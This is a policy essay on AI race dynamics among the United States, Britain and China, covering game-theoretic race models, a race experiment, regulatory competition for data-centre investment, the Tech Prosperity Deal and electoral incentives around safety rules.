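Enmity between Washington and London is low. Britain uses American models and would share in many of the benefits if an American company built a powerful and safe AI. It therefore has little reason to prefer a serious risk of disaster to an American success. With two teams and µ = 1, enmity up to 0.5 is compatible with complete safety if neither team knows its own capability.

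Low enmity gives less protection when each team knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster then stays at about 1 in 3 even as enmity approaches zero. Even a team that doesn't mind who wins has reason to fear that, if it became more careful, it could lose to a weaker team that takes bigger risks. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the risk falls towards zero as enmity does. In the model, openness is therefore safer between allies, but secrecy is safer between enemies if it means that neither knows any team's capability, including its own.

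Britain barely has a team of its own, since Google owns DeepMind. Any dangerous racing that affects Britain and the United States must therefore come from American rivalry with China and from competition among companies. The rivalry with China plausibly involves much more enmity, while the competition among companies involves more teams. In the model, five companies with a moderate enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of their capabilities would run a 60 per cent risk of disaster when µ = 1. Nobody has measured µ or e for a real race, so the model is more useful for showing what raises the danger than for estimating it.

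### The commercial prize and the shared hazard

Companies have two reasons to go too fast. They want to win customers from one another, and each bears only part of the harm its haste may cause. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much each reason contributes in a detailed hypothetical scenario.

Three laboratories begin with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and end with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A larger share gets it there sooner but leaves less time for safety research to accumulate. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the future profits of all three. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize worth half the value of the industry, and a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating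 a rival by 2.5.

Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay must make the industry before a laboratory will accept it. Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard, which for small risks is nearly the same as the reduction in the probability of catastrophe. There are N laboratories, and each counts only V/N of the benefit. Against that it sets two costs of waiting a month. Its profits arrive later, which costs it the discount rate r, and it is less likely to win the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ is the sensitivity of the contest to a head start. The laboratory accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together, or

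V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that delays all three laboratories equally, none gains or loses a head start and together they take the whole hazard into account, so reducing the hazard by 0.25 points is enough to justify the delay. A racing laboratory therefore rejects delays that would be well worth it for the three jointly.

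| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Months to the end point | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Prize, but each laboratory counts all the harm its own research adds | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| Shared hazard, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize accounts for 91 per cent of that reduction if it is done first, but only 39 per cent if the laboratories already count all the harm from their own research. The order matters because a laboratory that counts only a third of the harm gives every private gain, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to harm. Averaging the two orders attributes 65 per cent of the extra risk to the contest and 35 per cent to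 the shared hazard. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent, making the shared hazard the larger cause.

Many of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. Gan also assumes the size of the prize, and fixes safety research at 5 per cent of computing power. The racing speed is an input too, because Gan sets capability research at 50 per cent and then finds the value of κ that would make companies choose that level. The large share for the contest therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be if profit-seeking laboratories raced that fast, but it is not evidence that the pull is that strong.

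The fit fails in some plausible cases. No value of κ produces the assumed speed if full-speed development takes less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 11.8 per cent. At such low risks, impatience and the shared hazard alone would make the laboratories go faster than the assumed speed. This is a serious limit because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median risk estimates of only 5 to 10 per cent, although they did not ask about a full-speed race.

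The 69-month figure also depends on computing power doubling every six months whatever the laboratories do. Computing power would grow about 2,900-fold over that period, while the companies used almost none of it to improve their models. Investors might well stop paying for the chips. A more modest version of the rule, which delays the end point by at most 12 months, still lowers the risk from 75 to 47 per cent.

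One company's restraint does far less. If a single laboratory cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also leaves the risk high. When every laboratory must spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, they all put the rest into capability research and the risk is still 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule with the same safety spending. For this reason, the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge that six companies signed in September 2026, does not slow the race in the model.

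The US government has authority over most of the leading laboratories and could impose a common rule on them, which no company can do by itself. Such a rule would address both the shared hazard and the contest for the prize, at least among American firms. However, the model does not include foreign competitors, so it cannot be used to answer the objection that China would catch up in the meantime.

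### Whether rivals can slow down by themselves

Under some conditions, companies may be able to restrain one another without a government. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. The danger then grows or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

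The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but racing at full speed is not.

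With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the middle band runs from 0.5 to 1. Inside it, both firms would be better off pacing together, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its lead for a short period of safety. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, the leader would lose about 1.5 per cent of the value of racing by slowing down. Each firm therefore does what it expects the other to do. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, a common comparison for the AI race, in which racing would be the best choice whatever the rival did. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, also rejects that comparison.

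Whether rivals race thus depends partly on how dangerous they believe AI to be. If both sides think the danger is small, they will race, but convincing evidence that it is large could make restraint stable without a treaty. Faster progress in safety also favours pacing. Public money for testing and safety research may therefore reduce rivalry as well as technical risk. Ordinary cost-benefit estimates leave out the effect on rivalry.

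Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. When a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. If the rival learns of that progress late enough, pacing collapses unless the hazard is high. The two models give different results because teams in the older one choose once and can't respond to what they learn, whereas firms in the newer one can punish a rival that speeds up. Real development takes years and competitors respond to each other, so inspections inside laboratories are more likely to ease a race than intensify it.

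Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are less optimistic about leaving safety to the companies. In their model, firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

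A company's decision to race is therefore poor evidence that it considers the danger small. The same reasoning could apply to a government that fears disaster but believes others will cause it anyway. Companies may also have selfish reasons to ask for regulation, because common limits would relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety. A government that refused to impose any limits would not necessarily be helping the industry.

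The models give different results for what happens if one firm holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors slow down too, which may benefit everyone. In Gan's scenario, competitors slow down only partly, and if the prize were smaller, a small act of restraint could make them speed up. The results differ less for rules that bind every firm, but the type of rule matters. In a market with few firms, taking away computing power may leave each with less to devote to safety, so that AGI arrives later but is more dangerous.

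### How people behave in a race

Real competitors may not calculate as carefully as the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play a race for money, with each person acting as a company. The main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of unsafe choices,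 up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

People took a lot of risk, choosing Unsafe from the second round on 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The difference was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

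The opponent's last move was more strongly associated with a player's behaviour. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made an unsafe move, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 70 per cent. The effect looks weaker in another regression that gives each pair its own baseline. For a player who had just played Safe, the odds were only a third higher after an opponent's unsafe move, and this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the larger effect may come from pairs that settled into risky play together.

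The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant, and only when the analysis controlled for first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

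The experiment also had no group without a competitor, so it cannot show how much risk the race itself added. There was no shared hazard either, since a setback hurt only the person who took the risk. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond to a rival's recklessness by becoming reckless themselves. But the players were risking a few pounds of their own, while a president or a company director also risks other people's lives.

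### From companies to governments

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its own safety level. A government can pass laws, fund tests and sometimes block a product, but companies decide the rest. American policy therefore involves two races, one among American companies and one between the United States and China. A common rule could reduce the pressure among the companies but also shrink the country's lead over China. How much added safety would justify a smaller lead depends on the size of the lead and on what the country would lose without it.

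Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the risk of losing control of AI was a reason for the United States to compete hard, because a country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to improve safety. The model with full information supports part of this argument, because the leader's safety is Δ/e, so doubling the lead doubles safety until it is complete. With a narrow lead, such as the 2.7 per cent that Stanford HAI measured in March 2026, the United States has little to give up for safety.

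The other half of the argument is that the leader would use its lead to improve safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that Aschenbrenner assumed this, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligent AI would pursue the goals its makers intended. The strategy also requires China to accept its position without attacking first or catching up. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

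A lead may matter less than both governments believe. The political scientist James Fearon, one of the sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligent AI. Others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. If they are right, coming second is less harmful than it seems, and the enmity term in the race model should be lower. But governments act on what they believe about a lead, so a mistaken belief that the winner takes everything would be enough to produce dangerous haste.

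This is why some critics say that talk of a race may create one. China might start racing if it came to believe the United States already was. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-associated actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from policies that favour speed.

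The middle band in Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how this could happen. Inside that band, the two sides may race or pace themselves with the same technology and market, depending on their expectations. A president who declares that a race is under way could therefore help to start it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but they do not test this. The firms in their model also lose only profits in a disaster, so governments that cared about the deaths as well should find it easier to hold back.

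The critics' evidence also has limits. A secret programme would leave few public signs, and Chinese companies do compete with American ones to make better models, whatever the Chinese government thinks about superintelligence. *Against Racing to AGI* argues more broadly that racing is in nobody's interest, because cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the same benefits at much lower risk. That argument is convincing only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping its commitments.

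The United States does not consistently act like a country in a desperate race either. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Such sales help a rival catch up, so fear of losing the lead cannot explain them, but commercial interest can, since they bring American companies revenue.

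## Competition for AI investment and whether lighter rules win it

In regulatory competition, governments adjust their rules to attract firms and investment from one another. This could lead a government to weaken its safety rules even if it had no hope of leading in AI, and the country it was competing with might be an ally.

### Why rules fall in some fields and spread in others

Economists call it a race to the bottom when countries weaken their rules to compete for investment. Suppose two countries want the same laboratory, and both have a safety rule that would cost the laboratory £10 million a year. If one country drops the rule, it may win the laboratory, so the other drops the rule too. The laboratory then goes where it would have gone anyway, and both countries have lost the protection.

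Strict rules can also spread. This tends to happen when a rule covers everything sold in a country, wherever it was made. A company can't avoid such a rule by moving its factory, so it must comply or give up its customers there. If the market is large, making one product to the strictest standard may be cheaper than making two versions. American law lets California set its own limits on car exhaust, other states have copied them, and carmakers design for them. Scholars call this the California effect, or the Brussels effect when the rules come from the European Union.

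Under company law, a firm can change its legal home almost for free by filing papers. About two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are incorporated in Delaware, though very few have their headquarters there. Scholars still disagree about whether Delaware attracted so many companies by favouring managers over shareholders or by offering expert courts and predictable law, so there is no clear race to the bottom even where moving is this easy.

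Factories are hard to move, and pollution rules seem to have driven few of them away. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. It also cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies as showing that such rules consistently drive innovation, but its footnote describes a narrower result, that strict but flexible rules typically raise productivity.

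The location of a data centre affects how it operates, as with a factory, whereas a company can register in Delaware without operating there. A research team falls somewhere in between. For either a data centre or a research team, dropping a rule changes a company's choice of site only if the rule would have cost the company more than the site's other disadvantages relative to the alternative.

### What the two governments offer

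Britain set out its offer to AI investors in the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote its 50 recommendations, and the government agreed to carry them out. They included more public computing power and AI Growth Zones, where ministers promise data centre developers quicker planning decisions and help with electricity. The plan also recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding its safety institute, although the budget that followed only maintained the institute's existing work. A year after the plan, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities* that the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments.

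There were five zones by October 2026. Alexander (2026) explains in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* that the government's draft planning policy goes further. Ministers, rather than local councils, would decide on data centres above 100 megawatts (MW), starting from a presumption of consent. Only one British data centre is that large today, but such sites make up 73 per cent of the capacity that operators are planning.

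Some of what the UK offers AI investors is public money. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* describes a £202 million guarantee from the state-owned National Wealth Fund for a Scottish developer, DataVita. In *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, Starmer (2026) promised to buy about £400 million of specialist AI chips, mainly to give British start-ups a customer. Public computing has been slower to arrive. Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns* reports that the public spending watchdog expects the national research supercomputer to close 13 months before its replacement can start.

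The American federal government offers land and faster permits. In January 2025 Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to lease sites for AI data centres to developers who would also supply new clean power. Trump replaced that order in July 2025 and dropped the clean-power condition. He told agencies to speed up permits for data centres needing more than 100 MW, and told the commerce secretary to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives, without naming a total. The energy department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Many states also offer tax exemptions.

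Most of these offers relax planning and environmental rules or lower the cost of building. They barely address frontier safety, and Britain had no law on frontier AI to relax, though ministers delayed an AI bill partly because they feared deterring investors. The burden of lighter planning rules falls mostly on people who live near data centres. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) found that 84 per cent of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both times after deciding to designate the groups' areas as growth zones.

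### The Tech Prosperity Deal

In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed a technology agreement covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, published by the White House, creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to any spending. Either government can withdraw, normally with 180 days' notice. The agreement was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal from May 2025.

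On AI, the US and UK governments said they intended to run joint research programmes, promote exports of chips, data centres and models, and advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". They also planned for CAISI and AISI to exchange staff and work together on measuring what the most advanced models can do. Nothing in the text requires Britain to weaken its oversight of frontier AI. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, warned that courting American firms could still put British regulatory power at risk.

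The dispute that followed was about other rules. In December 2025 Washington suspended the agreement, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Britain must first make substantial progress in the trade talks. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* attributes the suspension to American frustration over British regulations on food and industrial goods. ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* adds the Online Safety Act, which makes platforms protect users from harmful content, and the Digital Services Tax. The tax takes 2 per cent of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users and raises about £800 million a year.

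Officials resumed talks on nuclear technology in early 2026, but in the summer the United States threatened 100 per cent tariffs over digital taxes. Ventura (2026) reports in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that Britain then signalled it might reconsider its tax. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that by late October the deal was only partly under discussion again, with tax and online safety unresolved. The United States had also signed similar agreements with Japan, South Korea and Sweden, so its agreement with Britain gave Britain no special position.

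Britain was therefore under pressure to give up rules on tax, food and harmful content in exchange for investment and market access. Giving way on these would put economic gain ahead of other aims without necessarily raising the risk of an AI catastrophe. Britain could face the same pressure over a frontier safety law if it passed one that American companies disliked.

### What became of the £31 billion

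Ministers announced £31 billion of private investment along with the deal. The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* lists the pledges by company, and Microsoft accounts for about 70 per cent of the total.

| Company | Pledge in September 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22bn for infrastructure and operations, including a supercomputer with Nscale | Lack of grid power delays the supercomputer by years |
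| Google | £5bn over two years, including research and DeepMind | A data centre in Hertfordshire opened with the announcement |
| CoreWeave | £1.5bn, including a Scottish project with DataVita | DataVita raised £300m in August 2026 |
| AI Pathfinder | More than £1bn as a first step | Its £15bn project had collapsed by July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Stargate UK, with no separate sum | Paused in April 2026 |

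The £31 billion total combines spending on new buildings with the running costs of existing businesses. Google's £5 billion covered two years of its research and engineering in Britain, much of which it would probably have paid for without a deal. The release gave no separate sum for Stargate UK, so the project's pause did not directly reduce the total.

Stargate UK was a plan by OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the British firm Nscale to install up to 8,000 advanced chips in north-east England by early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. When OpenAI paused the plan, nobody had applied for planning permission at the main site. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) draws on Guardian investigations, which also found a working scaffolding yard on the site where Nscale was to build its supercomputer for Microsoft. The technology department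 admitted it was not actively auditing the companies' commitments. In October, Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* that a shortage of grid power will delay that supercomputer.

The growth zones have a similar record. Ministers said the zone in the North East could attract up to £20 billion on top of a £10 billion project by the investment firm Blackstone. In reply to a freedom of information request, the technology department later explained that the £20 billion was an estimate of what it would cost to use all of the site's electricity. europeanpowell, a critic of the programme who advised Spotlight on Corruption on its report, notes in *Zoned by the Applicants* that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government created the zone.

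In January 2026 the government announced £8.2 billion of private investment in Lanarkshire. By August DataVita had raised £300 million, less than 4 per cent of the announced total, and £200 million of that depended on a state guarantee. A Guardian investigation, summarised in Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026), found that the developers had misrepresented their plans for powering the site.

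Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the totals in City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid 'phantom funding' scrutiny*. He described them as a pipeline of projects at different stages, and pointed to working data centres in Lancashire and construction in the North East. Large projects take years, so low spending after one year doesn't prove that the companies were insincere. But because of that low spending, ministers who weigh a safety rule against an announced investment may be comparing a real protection with money that never comes.

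American investment totals need the same caution. In January 2025 Trump presented the original Stargate project at the White House as a $500 billion investment over four years, but that was the amount OpenAI and its partners intended to spend. The difference is that American AI investment is already very large.

### Whether London and Washington want the same projects

The two governments court the same firms. Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave and OpenAI all pledged to invest in Britain while building far more in the United States. For most of this period, the US government did not treat the British investment as a loss. The Tech Prosperity Deal included a promise to promote exports of data centres, and an American company still earns the profit from what it builds in Britain.

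On 20 November 2026, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Trump Threatens to Tax Tech Firms That Build Data Centers*, 2026). Such a tax would affect almost every large project on the British list, but Trump gave no rate or date and had not yet discussed the idea with staff. Building more data centres in the US would also be difficult, because voters had backed limits on them in 53 of 54 local ballots, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

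There is less evidence that the two governments have bid against each other for a particular project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused Stargate UK while cutting back its spending plans before a stock market listing. No American offer seems to have drawn the project away. In June 2026, Starmer announced that Reflection AI, an American start-up, would create a thousand jobs in Britain, and he credited British talent. For data centres, Britain's closest competitors may be other European countries with cheaper power. Nscale, for example, put €695 million into a project in Portugal.

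### Electricity, copyright and safety rules

OpenAI cited energy costs and regulation as its reasons for pausing Stargate UK. The Next Web reports that industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States or the Nordic countries. A data centre that draws 100 MW all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If the American price were $80 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $70 million a year in the United States and $280 million in Britain.

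The extra $210 million for electricity is more than two and a half times the £60 million a year that ministers had planned for AISI. Even if the owner of a single large data centre had to pay for all of AISI's work, electricity would be a much bigger reason to build elsewhere than the cost of safety testing.

According to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*, the regulation OpenAI objected to was copyright, meaning the rules on training models with other people's writing and art. It was not about catastrophic risk. It makes sense for a company to move because of copyright law, since it applies where the copying takes place. Abiri cites OpenAI's 2025 submission to a British consultation, which said that firms decide where to train models partly by regulatory clarity and ease of compliance. So some rules probably do influence where companies train their models.

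Most proposed frontier safety rules would give developers no reason to train models abroad. A duty to test a model before release, for example, usually applies to any model sold in the country, wherever it was trained. A rule that delayed a leading model for months could cost its developer far more than electricity, but the developer could avoid the rule only by not selling in that country. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

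Nscale's choice of Portugal fits this reasoning. Portugal applies the AI Act, which puts more duties on frontier model developers than British law does, yet it won the project because of its energy prices and planning conditions. This is only modest evidence, because the Act mainly concerns models sold in Europe and would have applied to them even if the companies had built in Britain.

Companies can more easily escape rules on development itself, such as limits on training or on using a powerful model internally. If Britain imposed one, Google could move some of DeepMind's work from London to California. The United States has less to fear, because few other countries could accommodate the laboratories and data centres it already has. Its large market also gives its government more power to make foreign companies comply. Britain therefore has more reason than the United States to worry that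 this type of rule would drive away investment.

Wider comparisons also suggest regulation is seldom the main influence. Anu Bradford, a law professor whose work Abiri uses, attributes Europe's weakness in technology mostly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration and rigid labour markets. Bradford accepts that digital rules impose real costs, particularly on small firms. None of this measures the effect of a frontier safety law, and a very strict one could matter more than the rules Europe has tried.

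### Abiri's case against deregulation

A government might drop safety rules to stay ahead of a rival power as well as to attract investment. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and examines whether it would achieve its aim of improving national security. The strategy makes sense only if a faster country can keep its lead, safety rules slow it down substantially, and being first adds more security than hasty development takes away. Abiri argues that none of these assumptions holds.

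A country's lead in AI does not last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model was 9.3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 but only 1.7 per cent ahead in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Knowledge spreads through published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs. Copying also gets cheaper, as the cost of running a model of a given quality fell about 280-fold in two years.

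Part of the convergence may reflect the limits of the tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in 2024, but the best models were nearing the maximum score. However, the lead was still narrow in March 2026 by Stanford HAI's measure.

*Rules need not slow development much.* Much of Abiri's evidence for this comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms try new products under supervision, and those firms raised 15 per cent more funding. Median review times for new American drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the system. These examples show that good administration helps, but the financial scheme gives firms extra support, and the drug regulator became faster partly because companies paid fees for more reviewers. Abiri also presents a survey as early evidence on AI regulation, but the 57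 per cent of institutional investors who wanted regulatory clarity in it were asked about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

China has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, which undermines the claim that American firms' Chinese rivals are unregulated. But the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by about six months. Abiri says most leading Chinese models later passed in weeks, once the paperwork was standard. A new approval system may therefore cause serious delays at first, even if it runs smoothly later.

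*Haste makes a country less secure.* Abiri expects weak rules to expose countries to disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term. Within a few years, models could help small groups make biological weapons. In the longer run, competing states might deploy systems that nobody can control. If each country deregulates because the others do, all become more vulnerable, which Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation".

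The best reply is that a short lead could be very valuable. The article itself cites a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argues that AI leaders may gain compounding advantages. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones with little human help, would make this more plausible because a lead of a few months might then grow. A short lead is also easy to lose. If the United States is only six months ahead, a delay like Ernie Bot's would erase its lead.

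The speed at which AI spreads is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If rivals can reproduce a dangerous ability within months, rules that bind only American laboratories may delay the danger without preventing it. Delay is still useful, because it gives defenders time and because followers often learn from the leader's products, so slowing the leader may slow them too. How useful it is depends on what governments do with the extra months.

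These objections apply to rules that cause long delays. They do not justify refusing precautions that take days or weeks, such as outside testing before release or reports of serious incidents, because these hardly affect the US lead over China. The objections are also of little use to British ministers, because Britain has no such lead to protect. The most it could gain by dropping a safety rule is investment, and cheaper electricity would probably attract more of that.

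## Elections, industry money and the timing of costs

A safety rule may drive away less investment than ministers fear, but its costs start at once and its benefits may not come for years. Suppose a rule takes 0.1 per cent off American GDP each year and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point over ten years. The cost is about $31 billion a year, or some $90 for every American. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, and each life is valued at the usual $10 million, the reduction in risk is worth $100,000 to each American, far more than the rule would cost.

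The rule is still unattractive to a politician facing an election in two years. If the benefit builds up evenly, the rule prevents a catastrophe before polling day in 2 cases out of 1,000. In the other 998, the only difference by then is that people are slightly poorer. Even in the 2 cases, voters see only that no disaster happened, so nobody learns that the rule worked.

### What voters reward after a disaster

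The best-known evidence that elections work this way comes from floods and storms. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US presidential election results in each county with federal spending there on disaster relief and preparedness. They tested whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more, controlling for the damage and earlier voting patterns.

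Voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. Presidents who want votes therefore have an incentive to wait and spend on relief after a disaster, even though this costs the country far more.

Voters' gratitude for disaster relief does not last long. After the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood, the main governing party gained about 7 percentage points in the flooded areas. It kept roughly a quarter of that gain at the next election and none at the one after.

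Later theorists doubt that such results prove voters foolish. *Learning about Voter Rationality*, by Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, shows that sensible voters may also change their minds after a disaster, because it reveals how well the government had prepared. Sean Gailmard and John Patty suggest that voters may also withhold credit for prevention because they can't easily tell whether a politician is spending to address a real danger or to benefit a contractor. Opponents of AI regulation often voice a similar suspicion, accusing the leading laboratories of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

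If voters are rational but badly informed, evidence can change what they reward. But learning from disasters works only if the early ones are small. After an irreversible loss of control over AI, there would be no later election in which voters could punish the government.

### How much of the economy depends on AI

The immediate cost of slowing down is higher when a large part of the economy depends on AI. Stanford HAI counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, about 0.9 per cent of GDP. A rule that cut this investment by a tenth would reduce spending by close to 0.1 per cent of GDP, the same as the cost in the example above.

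AI's share of growth is much larger than its share of output. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 per cent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. He thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries might have made up about half of the lost growth. The United States also imports much of the equipment, so the spending adds less to American output.

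The White House has used this dependence as an argument. Trump's technology adviser David Sacks warned in November 2025 that a "reversal" on AI investment could bring on a recession (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

California is a clear example of a government that needs the AI boom to continue. *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* (Walters, 2026) reports that income tax revenue is running well above projections, partly because people have grown rich selling shares in AI companies such as Anthropic. Gabe Petek, the state legislature's budget analyst, warned that if the boom turns out to be a bubble, California's reserves and borrowing capacity will not cover the shortfall. The state would almost certainly have to cut spending or raise more revenue within a couple of years.

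Share prices could fall well before a rule reduced anybody's sales, because they depend on growth that investors expect. Walters notes that Anthropic's valuation briefly reached $2 trillion in November 2026. In the first half of the year the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

Britain's growth depends far less on AI than America's does. Stanford HAI counted $4.5 billion of private AI investment in Britain in 2024, about 0.12 per cent of GDP. The American share was about three times as high. Britain's main exposure is through share prices. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that valuations of AI companies looked stretched and that a sharp correction could hurt the British economy. British savers own many of these shares through their pensions, but the shares' value depends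 on American companies and policy. A British safety rule would therefore put little growth at risk, and Britain could not prevent a crash by refusing to adopt one.

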